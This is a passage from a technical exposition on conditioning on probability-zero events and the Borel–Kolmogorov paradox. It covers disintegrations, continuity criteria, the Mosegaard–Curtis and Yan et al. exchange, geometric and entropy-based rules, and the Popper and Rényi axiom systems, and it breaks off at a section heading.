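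Symmetry can sometimes replace the calculation. Chang and Pollard consider a distribution that is unchanged by a group of transformations, such as rotations. If the transformations also map each level set of the variable to itself, then they leave almost every conditional distribution unchanged. (The proof needs a countable set of transformations that can stand in for the whole group, and rotations have one.) For example, rotations about the origin preserve the joint distribution of two independent standard normals, X₁ and X₂, and map each circle X₁² + X₂² = t to itself. Given t, the point (X₁, X₂) is therefore uniform on its circle. The argument fails for longitude on the globe, because a rotation that slides the Greenwich great circle along itself carries the other meridians onto circles that are not meridians. The same rotation does map each parallel of the tilted globe to itself, which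 is why the tilted globe gave a uniform answer.

### A Gaussian observed through an ellipse

Da Costa and colleagues use an example in which the restricted density and the disintegration have their peaks in different places. The outcome is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, with two independent standard normal coordinates. Its density is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), so it falls with distance from the origin. The agent observes

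y = x₁² + 4x₂².

The level set is an ellipse. Its long axis runs along x₁ and ends at ±√y, and its short axis runs along x₂ and ends at ±√y/2.

The ends of the short axis are nearer to the origin, so the original density is higher there. It is proportional to exp(−y/8) at those ends and to exp(−y/2) at the ends of the long axis. The restricted density is therefore exp(3y/8) times as high at the short-axis ends as at the long-axis ends, and it peaks at the short-axis ends for every positive reading.

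The disintegration divides these values by the length of the gradient. The gradient of x₁² + 4x₂² is (2x₁, 8x₂), which has length 2√y at the long-axis ends and 4√y at the short-axis ends. This halves the ratio of the short-axis density to the long-axis density, to exp(3y/8)/2. The ratio is below 1, so the long-axis ends have the higher density, until y reaches (8/3) ln 2, or about 1.85. Points in between never have the highest density, because the logarithm of f/J is a convex function of x₁² along the ellipse and so is largest at an endpoint.

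| Reading y | Restricted density, short-axis end relative to long-axis end | Disintegration, short-axis end relative to long-axis end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 20.1 | 10.0 |

About 35% of readings fall below 1.85. For these, the two densities peak at opposite ends of the ellipse.

The reason is that the ellipses are unevenly spaced. The ellipses for y = 1 and y = 1.1 are about 0.049 apart at the ends of the long axis and 0.024 apart at the ends of the short axis. An agent that knows only that the reading is between 1 and 1.1 has learned that the point lies in the band between these ellipses. Because the band is twice as wide at the ends of the long axis, a given length of it holds more probability there, even though the original density is lower.

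The restricted densities fail the averaging requirement. Consider the event that |x₁| is more than twice |x₂|, which covers the parts of each ellipse near the ends of its long axis. Its probability is about 0.30 before any observation. After a reading of y = 1, it is 0.44 under the disintegration and 0.34 under the restricted density. Over all readings, the disintegration's values average 0.30, but the restricted density's average about 0.23. An agent that used the restricted density would therefore expect, before looking, that its probability for the event would fall from 0.30.

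The restricted density also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the agent records 2x₂ instead of x₂. The ellipse becomes a circle, the gradient has constant length along it, and the restricted density agrees with the disintegration. For y = 1, the change of units moves the restricted density's probability for the event from 0.34 to 0.44, which is the disintegration's value in both units. Some geometric rules still use the restricted density because, once the units are fixed, it depends only on the ellipse and not on neighbouring ellipses.

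Even for the disintegration, the position of a peak depends on how distance is measured. On the circle, the disintegration's density per unit of length is always highest at the points that were the ends of the short axis. No probability has changed, but a unit of length now covers a different share of each arc. An agent that reports only its "most probable" outcome should therefore say how it measures distance.

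### Which posterior at a single reading?

Two disintegrations may disagree on a set of readings with probability zero, so the definition doesn't determine the posterior at any single reading that has probability zero. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with the bus model. After a wait of exactly 42 minutes, the usual formula gives Gamma(3,44), with a mean rate of about 0.07 buses per minute. They replace that posterior with the density e^(−θ), whose mean is 1, and keep all the others. The new family averages back just as well, because the change affects only one reading.

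They consider such changes trivial because, if one person uses the original family and another the altered one, the probability that a reading ever makes them disagree is zero. Saad concludes more generally that a disintegration has statistical meaning through its average behaviour over random readings, not through its value at a single reading.

This defence works only if both people choose their families before the reading. Every possible reading has probability zero, so someone who chose afterwards could defend any posterior. The exceptional set can also be much larger than one point. In a continuous model, the numbers with finitely many decimal places together have probability zero, so the definition permits an absurd posterior at every value a digital display can show.

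Continuity, which requires nearby readings to have nearby posteriors, rules out these alterations. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On computability and disintegration*, prove that two disintegrations agree at any reading in the support where both are continuous. If they disagreed there, then by continuity they would also disagree at every reading in some small neighbourhood. That neighbourhood has positive probability because the reading is in the support, but two disintegrations can disagree only on a set of probability zero. So in the bus model, Gamma(3,44) is the only continuous choice at 42 minutes.

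The mathematician Tue Tjur approached the question through limits. The ratio formula can condition on any set of readings with positive probability. A value has the Tjur property if the resulting distributions approach the same limit however such sets close in on the value. Ackerman and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, every value has this property exactly when there is a unique continuous disintegration. *On Conditioning Brownian Particles to Coalesce* (2020) contains a similar result for a single value in the support.

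Some readings have no continuous posterior. Suppose Y is uniform between −1 and 1, and a lamp is on when Y is positive and off when it is negative. If the reading is exactly 0, the probability that the lamp is on depends on the window used around 0. It is 1/2 if the window extends equally far on both sides, 2/3 if it extends twice as far above 0 as below, 1 if it lies only above, and 0 if it lies only below. Ackerman and colleagues call Tjur's conditions "rather restrictive", although the conditions hold wherever the densities involved are continuous and the reading's own density is positive.

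The agent should also use the ratio formula instead of continuity when a reading has positive probability. Suppose that one gauge in ten is stuck at exactly 5, while the others give readings spread continuously from 0 to 10. A reading of 5 then comes from a stuck gauge with probability 1, while any other reading comes from a working one. If the agent extended the posteriors for nearby readings to 5, it would wrongly conclude that the gauge was working.

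Choosing by continuity also requires knowing which readings are close to one another, which the partition into level sets doesn't specify. Suppose we swap only the labels "2" and "42" on the waits. The partition stays the same, but continuity in the new labels would give an agent that had waited 42 minutes Gamma(3,4), the posterior for a 2-minute wait. For a physical instrument, there is usually a good reason to call 41.9 and 42 close, but that reason comes from the instrument, not the probability distribution.

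Even a unique continuous answer may be impossible to compute. Ackerman and colleagues describe an earlier construction of theirs in which every value has the Tjur property, yet no computer program can calculate a disintegration, even on a large share of the readings. In 2015 they showed that finding the continuous disintegration is, in general, exactly as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence whose rate of convergence is unknown. A cleverer algorithm therefore won't always help, though the usual models with explicit densities don't have this problem.

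### When the observed cell gets probability zero

After learning which cell of a partition it is in, an agent should give that cell probability 1. A conditional distribution that does this is called proper. The first property in the definition of a disintegration requires properness at almost every reading. But Kolmogorov's definition also applies to sigma-algebras that no real-valued measurement generates, and for those properness can fail completely.

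One example is an endless sequence of independent fair coin tosses, with two sequences in the same cell if they agree from some toss onwards. The corresponding tail sigma-algebra contains the events that don't depend on any finite number of tosses, such as "the proportion of heads approaches 1/2". Kolmogorov proved that every such event has probability 0 or 1. The agent's original distribution therefore passes the averaging test unchanged, since both totals are 0 over an event of probability 0 and P(A) over an event of probability 1.

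But each cell contains only countably many sequences, since there are countably many ways to change finitely many tosses. Each sequence has probability zero, so the cell does too. After conditioning on the tail sigma-algebra, the agent gives probability zero to whichever cell contains the actual sequence.

*0-1 Laws for Regular Conditional Distributions* (Berti and Rigo, 2007) shows that a regular conditional distribution is proper, except on a set of outcomes with total probability zero, exactly when the sigma-algebra is countably generated after some event of probability zero is removed. The tail sigma-algebra of the coin tosses fails this condition, but σ(Y) satisfies it for every real-valued Y. So an agent that conditions on a reading, or on a finite list of readings, gets a proper distribution with probability one.

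For other sigma-algebras, Berti and Rigo mention alternatives that are proper at every outcome but give up countable additivity or measurability. Without countable additivity, an agent's probabilities may also violate conglomerability, the requirement that an event's overall probability lie within the range of its conditional probabilities.

### The choice of variable

The averaging requirement excluded the restricted densities on the ellipses, but it can't decide between the difference and the ratio for the event X = Y, because conditioning on either one satisfies it. If X and Y are uniform between 0 and 1, conditioning on the ratio Y/X gives probability 3/4 to X being above 1/2 when the ratio is 1. The probability is also 3/4 at every ratio below 1, and these ratios make up half of all cases. It is 1 − r²/4 at a ratio r between 1 and 2, and 0 above 2. The average over all ratios is 1/2,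 which is the correct overall probability. Conditioning on the difference Y − X gives 1/2 when the difference is 0, and the average over all differences is also 1/2.

Each family of conditional distributions is the disintegration for its own variable, and each is continuous at X = Y. The averaging definition alone would let an agent that measures the difference use the ratio's answer when the difference is exactly 0, because this changes the answer for only one reading. Requiring continuity rules out this substitution, but only once the agent has chosen the difference as its variable.

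Saad holds that there is no canonical way to condition on the equality of two continuous quantities. A sensor gives an agent a family of level sets, each containing the outcomes that produce the same reading. An agent told only that X = Y knows one member of the family and has to get the rest from another source.

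## Should the answer depend on how the event is described?

Let X and Y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that learns X = Y gives probability 1/2 to X being above 1/2 if it conditions on the difference X − Y, and 3/4 if it conditions on the ratio X/Y. The event contains the same outcomes either way. Some authors accept both answers because they think the agent is answering two different questions. Others hold that the same event should give the same probability, and a few have proposed rules for finding that probability.

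### Different partitions, different questions

The philosophers Zalán Gyenis, Gábor Hofer-Szabó and Miklós Rédei defended the first view in 2017. Mosegaard and Curtis (2026) summarize the argument in their response to Yan and colleagues, then reject it. According to the argument, two agents that condition on the same event through different sigma-algebras have conditioned on different information. They have not merely changed coordinates, because that would have left the partition unchanged.

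Many people still feel that the distribution on a great circle ought to be uniform. Trésor and Lukashchuk credit Gyenis and his colleagues with the observation that this intuition comes from geometry and not from probability. An equal-area map shows why. On a map of a globe of radius 1, each point's horizontal position is its longitude in radians and its height is the sine of its latitude. Every region has the same area, and so the same probability, on the map as on the globe. A meridian becomes a vertical line of length 2. If equal lengths of that line are equally probable, a point on it has probability 1/2 of lying within 30 degrees of the equator, compared with 1/3 if equal lengths of the meridian on the globe are equally probable. The probabilities of regions give no reason to prefer either answer, because they are the same in both cases.

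Gyenis and his colleagues also offered a general procedure for conditioning, but Bungert and Wacker argue in an appendix that it fails for zero-probability events. The procedure begins with new probabilities for the events in a sigma-algebra. To extend them to any other event, the agent takes that event's old conditional probability given the sigma-algebra and averages it using the new probabilities.

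Bungert and Wacker test this on a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, with the observation that it is exactly 0. The relevant sigma-algebra contains "the number is 0", "the number is not 0", the certain event and the impossible one. Because the outcome 0 had probability zero, the old conditional probabilities have an arbitrary value at 0, which they call C. Giving "the number is 0" a new probability of 1 requires C = 1, but "the number is not 0" must then get probability 0, which requires C = 0. They conclude that no choice of C works.

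This argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition of conditional expectation allows a different C for each event. With C = 1 for "the number is 0" and C = 0 for its negation, the extension is consistent. The more basic objection succeeds. The procedure requires the extension to be continuous in a sense that keeps every event with old probability zero at zero, so the extension can't give probability 1 to what the agent has just observed. Dropping this requirement still doesn't give a definite answer, because for the line X = Y the four-event sigma-algebra permits any distribution along the line. So the procedure can't handle a zero-probability event taken alone, but the claim that different sigma-algebras correspond to different questions doesn't depend on its being able to.

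### Two names for one planet

Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, report a complaint by the philosopher Michael Rescorla that the usual account stipulates, without explaining why, that a rational agent should care which sigma-algebra an event comes from. Rescorla himself treats the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox as a case where the way someone represents a thing rationally affects their credences (degrees of belief) about it.

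The standard example of such a case is Venus, which ancient astronomers called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. An astronomer could be certain that Phosphorus is Phosphorus and still doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although both statements express the fact that Venus is Venus. Similarly, a person's credence given "the difference is 0" might reasonably differ from their credence given "the ratio is 1".

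The comparison works best for someone who hasn't noticed that the two descriptions are equivalent. An astronomer who learns that both names refer to one planet has no further reason to treat them differently. But an agent that can prove that the difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1 still gets 1/2 from one description and 3/4 from the other, so ignorance of the equivalence can't explain the disagreement. A better explanation is that each description suggests a different meaning of "nearly equal", and the agent's answer depends on which meaning it uses.

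### Two equal wave speeds

In the physical sciences, dependence on description looks more like an error. In *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*, Mosegaard and Curtis (2024) assume that a property of a physical system and its probability distribution must not change when a scientist switches variables. Two analysts with the same information should reach the same conclusions about the world.

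In their simplest example, waves travel at unknown speeds v₁ and v₂ through two blocks of material, each one unit wide. Given the measured travel times, all pairs of speeds within some region are equally probable. The analyst then adds the condition that the two speeds are equal. Restricting the density to the line v₁ = v₂ makes every possible common speed v equally probable.

The analyst could also have worked with slowness, s = 1/v, the time a wave needs to cross one unit. Converting the joint density from speeds to slownesses multiplies it by v₁²v₂², which is v⁴ on the line. Converting the density along the line back from slowness to speed divides it by v². The result is proportional to v², where the first calculation gave a constant. If the common speed can be anything from 1 to 2, the probability that it exceeds 1.5 is 0.50 when the analyst works with speeds and 0.66 with slownesses.

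This disagreement arises for the same reason as the one between the difference and the ratio. If two slownesses are within ε of each other, the speeds are within about εv² of each other, so a fixed margin for slowness allows a wider margin for speed when the speeds are high.

Yan and colleagues replied in March 2026 that the example departs from Bayesian inference at its last step. Conditioning on travel times is legitimate because they are measured variables, but no such variable is specified for the event v₁ = v₂. The original model assigned probability zero to equal speeds, and the analyst is now using it for a case it was never designed to handle. They recommend changing the model. An analyst who knows that the speeds are equal can put a prior on a single speed. One who is unsure can add a parameter for the probability that they are equal, which gives equality a positive probability.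 One who thinks that the speeds are merely similar can use a prior in which they are correlated.

This advice works, but it requires the analyst to supply a prior that the original model left out. If a single speed is uniform between 1 and 2, it exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.50. If a single slowness is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the speed exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.33. Either prior gives consistent results in any units once the analyst has chosen it, but the model with two speeds doesn't determine which one to choose.

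In April 2026, Mosegaard and Curtis answered that they had meant the example as a *reductio ad absurdum*. They wrote that practitioners widely use the method, so anyone who criticizes it is agreeing with them. In October, Yan and colleagues added a reply to their note. They agreed that taking the restricted density is not a valid way to get a posterior, but pointed out that the theory of conditioning never recommends it.

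Both sides now reject the method but disagree about whether its failure discredits Bayesian inference. Yan and colleagues have the better case, because Mosegaard and Curtis's conclusion would also rule out the ordinary update on an exact reading, even though the factor introduced by a change of scale cancels in that update.

### Turning a reading into a relation

Mosegaard and Curtis give examples in which relabelling the data appears to change the result. In one, they estimate the size of the measurement error from three readings by choosing the size that makes the readings most probable. The estimate is 0.47 with the original readings, 1.03 when they replace the first reading with its tangent, and 1.5 when they replace it with its square. Yan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the Jacobian, which Mosegaard and Curtis evaluate at the reading the unknown parameters predict instead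 of the observed reading. Mosegaard and Curtis respond that their critics forgot to transform the prediction along with the data.

A smaller example shows what has gone wrong. An instrument measures an unknown quantity m with an error that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and all values of m were equally probable beforehand. The instrument reads 2, so m is now uniform between 1.5 and 2.5. Recording the square of the reading leaves this posterior unchanged, as with the wait for the bus.

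Mosegaard and Curtis instead introduce the error-free datum as a separate quantity D, here uniform between 1.5 and 2.5, and then condition on D = m exactly. This gives the correct answer in the original units. If the datum and the prediction are both squared, the relation becomes D² = m². Allowing the squares to differ by up to ε lets D differ from m by about ε/(2m), so the density of m becomes proportional to 1/m, and the probability that m exceeds 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

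This formulation replaces an exact reading with an exact relation, which introduces the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. An agent that conditions on the reading avoids it.

Yan and colleagues did concede in October that their March note had wrongly extended the Jacobian criticism to an example about the most probable pair of values for a gas's temperature and density. With one choice of constants, that pair has temperature 1 in the original variables and 1.65 in another set of variables for the same gas. They accept that the peak of a probability density moves in this way. They regard this as a reason not to summarize a posterior by its peak, since the posterior gives any region the same probability in both sets of variables.

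### Meteorites on a great circle

Mosegaard and Curtis's broader argument doesn't depend on calculation errors. They grant that conditional expectations make the mathematics consistent, but they also demand what they call physical consistency, which means that the same physical information must lead to the same physical conclusion whatever mathematics one uses. They say the theory of conditional expectations fails this test on the sphere because its answer varies with the sigma-algebra.

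Suppose meteorites strike a planet uniformly over its surface. An observer reports that one family of meteorites, with similar orbits, will land on a particular great circle, but doesn't say where on the circle. A surveyor can locate the impacts without coordinates by measuring their distances from three fixed points with a metre stick. As the impacts accumulate, the fraction of them per metre of the circle approaches a definite density. Mosegaard and Curtis hold that this density is constant along the circle, and that no choice of sigma-algebra can affect it.

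Yan and colleagues answer that the observer must have learned about the circle somehow. If the observer found out which meridian the meteorites would hit, that process fixes the partition. Checking only whether they would hit one particular meridian makes sense if that meridian was special in a way that gave a hit positive probability from the start. In both cases, modeling how the observation was made removes the ambiguity.

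A constant density doesn't follow from the facts Mosegaard and Curtis give, though they are right that nobody's choice of mathematics can change where meteorites land. The family could, for example, arrive as a thin sheet of evenly spaced, parallel paths in the plane of the great circle, with negligible gravity. If the planet doesn't rotate, the sheet hits only the half of the circle that faces it. The impacts are densest at the point the sheet meets head-on, and their density falls off as the cosine of the angle from that point, so half of them land within 30 degrees of it. If the planet rotates steadily about an axis perpendicular to the sheet, the impacts spread evenly around the circle over time.

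Either family could belong to a larger population of meteorites that strikes the whole planet uniformly. The orbits and the rotation determine a single density on the circle, but the observer's report leaves them out, so the agent needs more physical information to find it.

### Uniqueness and Equivalence

Meehan and Zhang reach much the same view through an argument about physical probability, or chance. In their example, two projectiles are about to hit separate obstacles. Their speeds after impact, X and Y, are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 metre per second. What is the chance that the first projectile is travelling faster than half a metre per second, given that the two speeds are equal?

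Meehan and Zhang consider two principles:

- **Uniqueness.** This chance is well defined, and the description of the set-up is enough to determine it.
- **Equivalence.** If another event necessarily occurs exactly when the speeds are the same, then conditioning on that event gives the same chance.

Both seem reasonable. The set-up appears to include everything relevant, and if two events can't occur without each other, it is hard to see how learning of one could raise a chance that learning of the other leaves unchanged. But the limit for the difference gives 1/2, and the limit for the ratio gives a higher value. "The difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" are necessarily equivalent, so Equivalence requires the same answer for both, and the set-up does not determine which answer that is.

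Meehan and Zhang give a counterexample to the claim that the difference is the natural measure of closeness. In their example, two counties had populations of 10 and 20 in 1918, and 100 and 110 in 2018. The difference is the same in both years, yet there is a clear sense in which the populations were closer in 2018. Meehan and Zhang also imagine a people who measure speed on a logarithmic scale, so that their natural difference between two speeds corresponds to our ratio.

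The independence of the two speeds does not justify the answer 1/2, because learning that two independent outcomes match can change the probabilities for the first. Suppose two independent coins each land heads with probability 0.6. They match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the probability that the first landed heads, given a match, is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

The principle holds for quantities with finitely many equally likely values. Extending it to the projectiles' speeds, which are uniform, implies that learning of a match leaves the chances alone. But the same reasoning gives a different answer for their kinetic energies. If the projectiles have equal masses, their energies match exactly when their speeds match. The energies are also independent of each other, but they are not uniform, because energy grows with the square of speed. When quantities have finitely many values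 that are not equally likely, a match does change the probabilities, so extending that result to the energies implies that learning of the same match changes the chances.

Replacing the continuous range with small steps doesn't help either. If we divide the range of speeds into 1,000 equal steps and both speeds fall in the same step, the chance that the first projectile is fast is 0.5. If we use equal steps of energy instead, the chance is about 0.13 with 1,000 steps and about 0.08 with a million, and it approaches 0 as the steps become finer.

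Meehan and Zhang keep Equivalence and reject Uniqueness. They allow that credences may depend on how a person represents an event, as Rescorla proposes, but find this much less plausible for chances, which belong to the physical world. On their view, the chance has one true value, but the description of the projectiles leaves out information needed to determine it, probably some physical feature of the set-up.

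They have no general account of what that feature is. They work from Kac and Slepian's treatment of random signals, where the time window is the right choice because it reproduces the frequencies in a long record. They acknowledge that this reasoning won't cover every case. For instance, a single launch of two projectiles has no long record.

Meehan and Zhang also worry that the paradox undermines calculations that scientists rely on. They cite a study of gamma rays scattering off an obstacle, which treats two scattering angles as independent and concludes that learning one exactly gives no information about the other. This example seems safe if a detector measures the first angle, because the agent then conditions on a variable, and independence guarantees that the unchanged distribution for the second angle is a correct posterior. The worry applies to conditions such as "the two speeds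 are equal" when they don't come from an instrument's reading.

### A rule based on length and area

If the set-up doesn't determine an answer, one could add a general rule that does. Mosegaard and Curtis mention one that Mosegaard and Albert Tarantola proposed in 2002. It relies on a metric, which gives the distance between any two outcomes. Bungert and Wacker have since worked out a geometric rule in detail for ordinary Euclidean space.

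Their "canonically induced measure" is the restricted density. It has the same form as the ratio formula, but replaces the probabilities that would have been zero with integrals of the density along a curve or over a surface. It needs no conditioning variable.

Bungert and Wacker also prove that, under some technical conditions, conditioning on a variable gives the same answer as the rule when the variable's gradient has constant length along the curve or surface. The difference Y − X has a gradient of constant length on the line X = Y, but the ratio Y/X doesn't, so the rule gives 1/2, the same answer as conditioning on the difference.

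They don't recommend the rule for every zero-probability event. If an agent has measured a variable, they say it should condition on that variable and ignore the induced measure. Suppose X₁ is an unknown parameter and X₂ is noise, both standard normal, and an instrument measures X₂/X₁ as −1. The outcomes consistent with this reading form the line X₁ + X₂ = 0. For that line, the induced measure gives the same result as conditioning on the sum X₁ + X₂. But the agent should condition on the ratio, because the instrument measured the ratio and its reading means that the ratio was within some small error of −1.

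Bungert and Wacker then show that their rule can reproduce this answer if the plane is drawn with X₁ and the ratio as its axes, instead of X₁ and X₂. The same event becomes a straight line at a constant value of the ratio, and the induced measure on it is the ordinary posterior. The "canonical" answer therefore depends on which quantities serve as the axes. Yan and colleagues object to the whole approach on similar grounds. They write that events in probability should have meaning without a position in Euclidean space.

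### The closest distribution to the prior

In September 2025 Trésor and Lukashchuk proposed a rule that works with any metric and derives the answer from a principle of inference. The principle of maximum entropy tells an agent to adopt, among all the distributions that satisfy its new information, the one closest to its prior. Closeness here means low relative entropy. If the new distribution has density q and the prior has density p, the relative entropy is

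∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx.

Relative entropy is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. When an agent learns an event A of positive probability, its new distribution must give A probability 1. P. M. Williams showed in 1980 that the ratio formula gives the distribution that meets this requirement and is closest to the old one in relative entropy.

This fails when A has probability zero, because every distribution concentrated on A is infinitely far from the prior. Trésor and Lukashchuk therefore relax the requirement. Let d(x, A) be the distance from an outcome x to the nearest point of A. They require only that the average of d(x, A)² be at most some small number σ². (They cap large distances for technical reasons, and the cap doesn't affect the result.) The closest distribution to the prior then has a density proportional to

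p(x) exp(−a d(x, A)²),

where a depends on σ. This keeps the prior's shape but fades it out with distance from A. As σ shrinks to 0, a grows without limit and the probability gathers on A. The limiting distribution, when there is one, is the agent's answer.

Trésor and Lukashchuk prove that the limit exists under fairly mild conditions. It agrees with the ratio formula when A has positive probability, and with the division of densities when the agent reads one coordinate of a point in ordinary space. The limit therefore justifies both formulas, which textbooks usually introduce separately.

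The entropy principle does not fully resolve the paradox, though, because the answer still depends on the metric. Under the same conditions, the limiting probability of a part of A is its share of a thin band around A, which contains every point within some small distance of A. The metric determines the shape of this band. On the line X = Y, ordinary distance gives a band of constant width and the answer 1/2. If the agent instead measures distance between the logarithms of X and Y, the band widens in proportion to X, and the answer is 3/4.

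Trésor and Lukashchuk accept this dependence and build it into their theory. In their view, a probabilistic model consists of a prior and a metric, and disagreements about zero-probability events come from different metrics. They criticize Bungert and Wacker for prescribing one formula without justifying its geometry. They also consider a metric better than choosing a sigma-algebra for each event, because one metric covers every event in the model and keeps the answers coherent.

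Despite that coherence, their rule can violate the averaging requirement. If distance is measured along the globe's surface, the rule gives a uniform distribution on every meridian circle. The probability of being within 30 degrees of the equator then becomes 1/3 whichever meridian circle the agent hears about, although it was 1/2 beforehand. Their theorem about readings excludes this case because it requires the distance between two readings to be the same at every value of the other coordinate, and a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles. They also consider distances taken from a flat map on which every degree has the same length. The rule then gives the cosine density on a meridian and satisfies the averaging requirement. To meet the requirement, an agent that measures longitude therefore needs a metric suited to that measurement.

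### A circle on a disc

Changing the metric can change the answer even when the event is as simple as a circle. Suppose a point is uniformly distributed on a disc, and the agent learns that it lies on a particular circle with the same centre. With ordinary distances, a thin band around the circle has the same width all the way round, and both geometric rules make the point uniform in angle, so the probability that it lies within 45 degrees of the top or bottom of the circle is 1/2.

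Now halve the horizontal unit, so that horizontal distances count double and vertical ones stay the same. The disc becomes an ellipse, still with a uniform distribution, and every region keeps its old probability. The circle also becomes an ellipse. If θ is the original angle, measured from the right-hand side of the circle, the new length per degree is proportional to

√(1 + 3 sin²θ).

This is 1 at the sides and 2 at the top and bottom. The density is constant per unit of the new length, so the top and bottom of the circle get twice as much probability per degree as the sides. The probability of being within 45 degrees of the top or bottom rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

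The change occurs because the band's thickness now varies around the circle. At the sides, the band extends horizontally, and a fixed distance in the new units covers only half as much of the original disc. At the top, it extends vertically and is as thick as before.

An agent that had measured the point's distance from the centre in the original units would not face this problem, because it would condition on that distance and get a uniform angle, whatever scale it used to draw the disc.

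The same substitution of a metric for a variable occurs in the other examples:

| Event and question | Metric | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X = Y: is X above 1/2? | Ordinary distance | 0.50 |
| | Distance between logarithms | 0.75 |
| Equal wave speeds from 1 to 2: is the speed above 1.5? | Distance between speeds | 0.50 |
| | Distance between slownesses | 0.66 |
| Meridian circle: is the point within 30 degrees of the equator? | Distance along the globe | 0.33 |
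| | Distance on the flat map | 0.50 |
| Circle on a disc: is the point within 45 degrees of the top or bottom? | Equal units | 0.50 |
| | Horizontal distances doubled | 0.60 |

Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular metric. On a real disc, one can turn a ruler from horizontal to vertical, so a centimetre naturally counts equally in both directions. But if the horizontal axis is a temperature and the vertical axis is a pressure, there is no comparable way to decide how many degrees equal one pascal. For the wave speeds, both axes have the same units, but the analyst still has to decide whether to compare speeds or slownesses. Mosegaard and Curtis wanted an answer that would stay the same under this change of variables. The geometric rules give such an answer only after the analyst has chosen which variables to measure distance in.

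## Can conditional probability be taken as basic?

Geometric rules derive an answer for X = Y from the agent's original distribution and a choice of distance. In another proposal, the agent starts with conditional probabilities, including those given zero-probability events, instead of deriving them. The ordinary probability of A is then treated as its probability given something certain. The conditional probability of A given B depends only on A and B, so "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" must lead to the same answer because they are the same event.

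### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Hájek argues that the ratio formula is an analysis of a concept people already had, so it can be refuted, although textbooks usually present it as a definition. People judge what is likely on some condition without knowing any formula. One of his examples is a character in a Billy Joel song who is sure he will become a film star if he can leave town. If the formula only introduced a technical term, we could read its symbol as "the probability of A slash B" just as well as "the probability of A given B". But philosophers use it to explain learning, evidence and decisions, so it has to give the right values for the ordinary concept.

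The formula gives no value when P(B) is zero, and Hájek finds the same kind of trouble in other cases. His Four Horn theorem applies to any agent with probabilities for an uncountable collection of events over an uncountable set of outcomes. For uncountably many of those events, the agent must assign a probability of zero, an infinitesimal probability, an imprecise probability, or no probability at all. For example, an agent might put a party's probability of winning the next election only somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, or assign no probability to an action it is still deliberating about. Given that the party wins, or that the agent takes the action, an unrelated fair coin should still land heads with probability 1/2.

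Hájek rejects one possible defence of the ratio formula, that rational agents never give probability zero to anything possible. He argues that conditioning on evidence gives probability zero to everything the evidence excludes, so this rule would make ordinary learning irrational. It would also make an omniscient being irrational for being certain of how things are. He concludes that conditional probability is the more basic notion, and that the ratio formula constrains it when both probabilities in the ratio are precise and the denominator is positive.

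Easwaran accepts only part of this. A set of precise probabilities can represent an imprecise one, and the ratio formula then gives 1/2 at both ends of the election range (0.2/0.4 and 0.3/0.6). He also suggests that an agent's own options may be the background to its probabilities rather than events it conditions on. The remaining counterexamples are events with probability zero that the agent hasn't ruled out. They are enough for Hájek's purpose, since a single counterexample refutes an analysis.

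### Popper's axioms

The philosopher Karl Popper published a system of basic conditional probabilities in 1955 and simplified it in 1959. A, B and C stand for statements, and the system has six axioms, which Easwaran lists:

1. The conditional probabilities are not all the same number.
2. If P(A given C) = P(B given C) for every C, then P(C given A) = P(C given B) for every C.
3. P(A given A) = P(B given B).
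4. P(A and B given C) is at most P(A given C).
5. P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).
6. P(A given B) + P(not A given B) = P(B given B), unless P(C given B) = P(B given B) for every C.

Popper derived from his axioms that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and that P(A given A) = 1. Functions that satisfy these axioms are now called Popper functions.

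The fifth axiom, the multiplication rule, applies even when C has probability zero. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to X > 1/2 given X = Y, and probability 1/2 to X > 3/4 given both X = Y and X > 1/2. Then it must give probability 1/4 to X > 3/4 given X = Y. The rule keeps the agent's probabilities conditional on zero-probability events consistent with each other, but it doesn't provide the initial ones. If P(A) = 1/2 and P(B) = 0, the axioms allow P(A given B) to be any number from 0 to 1.

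The exception in the sixth axiom is for conditions such as contradictions, which philosophers call abnormal. Given a contradiction, every statement has probability 1, including the contradiction's negation. A statement with probability zero can still be normal, which makes the system useful for exact readings.

Easwaran points out that a Popper function doesn't help an agent take back evidence. Suppose the agent learns A and later learns "not A". Conditioning on everything it has learned then means conditioning on "A and not A", which makes all its probabilities 1. Popper functions therefore don't solve Hájek's die example, in which the agent learns that a die has landed odd and then sees it showing a four.

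### Rényi's chosen conditions

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi had a different motive for the system he published in English in 1955. Statisticians sometimes want to treat every real number as equally likely, so they start with a constant density over the whole line. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it an improper prior. The conditional probabilities still make sense. For example, given that the number is between 0 and 4, the probability that it is between 0 and 1 is 1/4.

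Rényi chooses a family of sets of outcomes to serve as conditions. The family contains the union of any two of its members but not the empty set, and some countable list of its members covers all the outcomes. Given each condition, the probabilities must be countably additive, and the condition itself must have probability 1. The multiplication rule must hold whenever B, C and "B and C" all belong to the family.

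Rényi's system differs from Popper's in two ways. Popper allows every statement as a condition, while Rényi's family of conditions can leave out many events. If it leaves out the set of all outcomes, there are no unconditional probabilities, as with the improper prior. Rényi also requires countable additivity, which Popper's system can't express because its statements are finite.

Philosophers often mention the two systems together as ways to condition on events of probability zero, but Easwaran notes that in Rényi's case this fits only his early work. In a 1970 textbook, Rényi added an axiom requiring P(B given C) to be positive whenever B is part of C and both are in the family. This excludes X = Y as a condition in any family that also contains the whole square.

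### Area, length and counting

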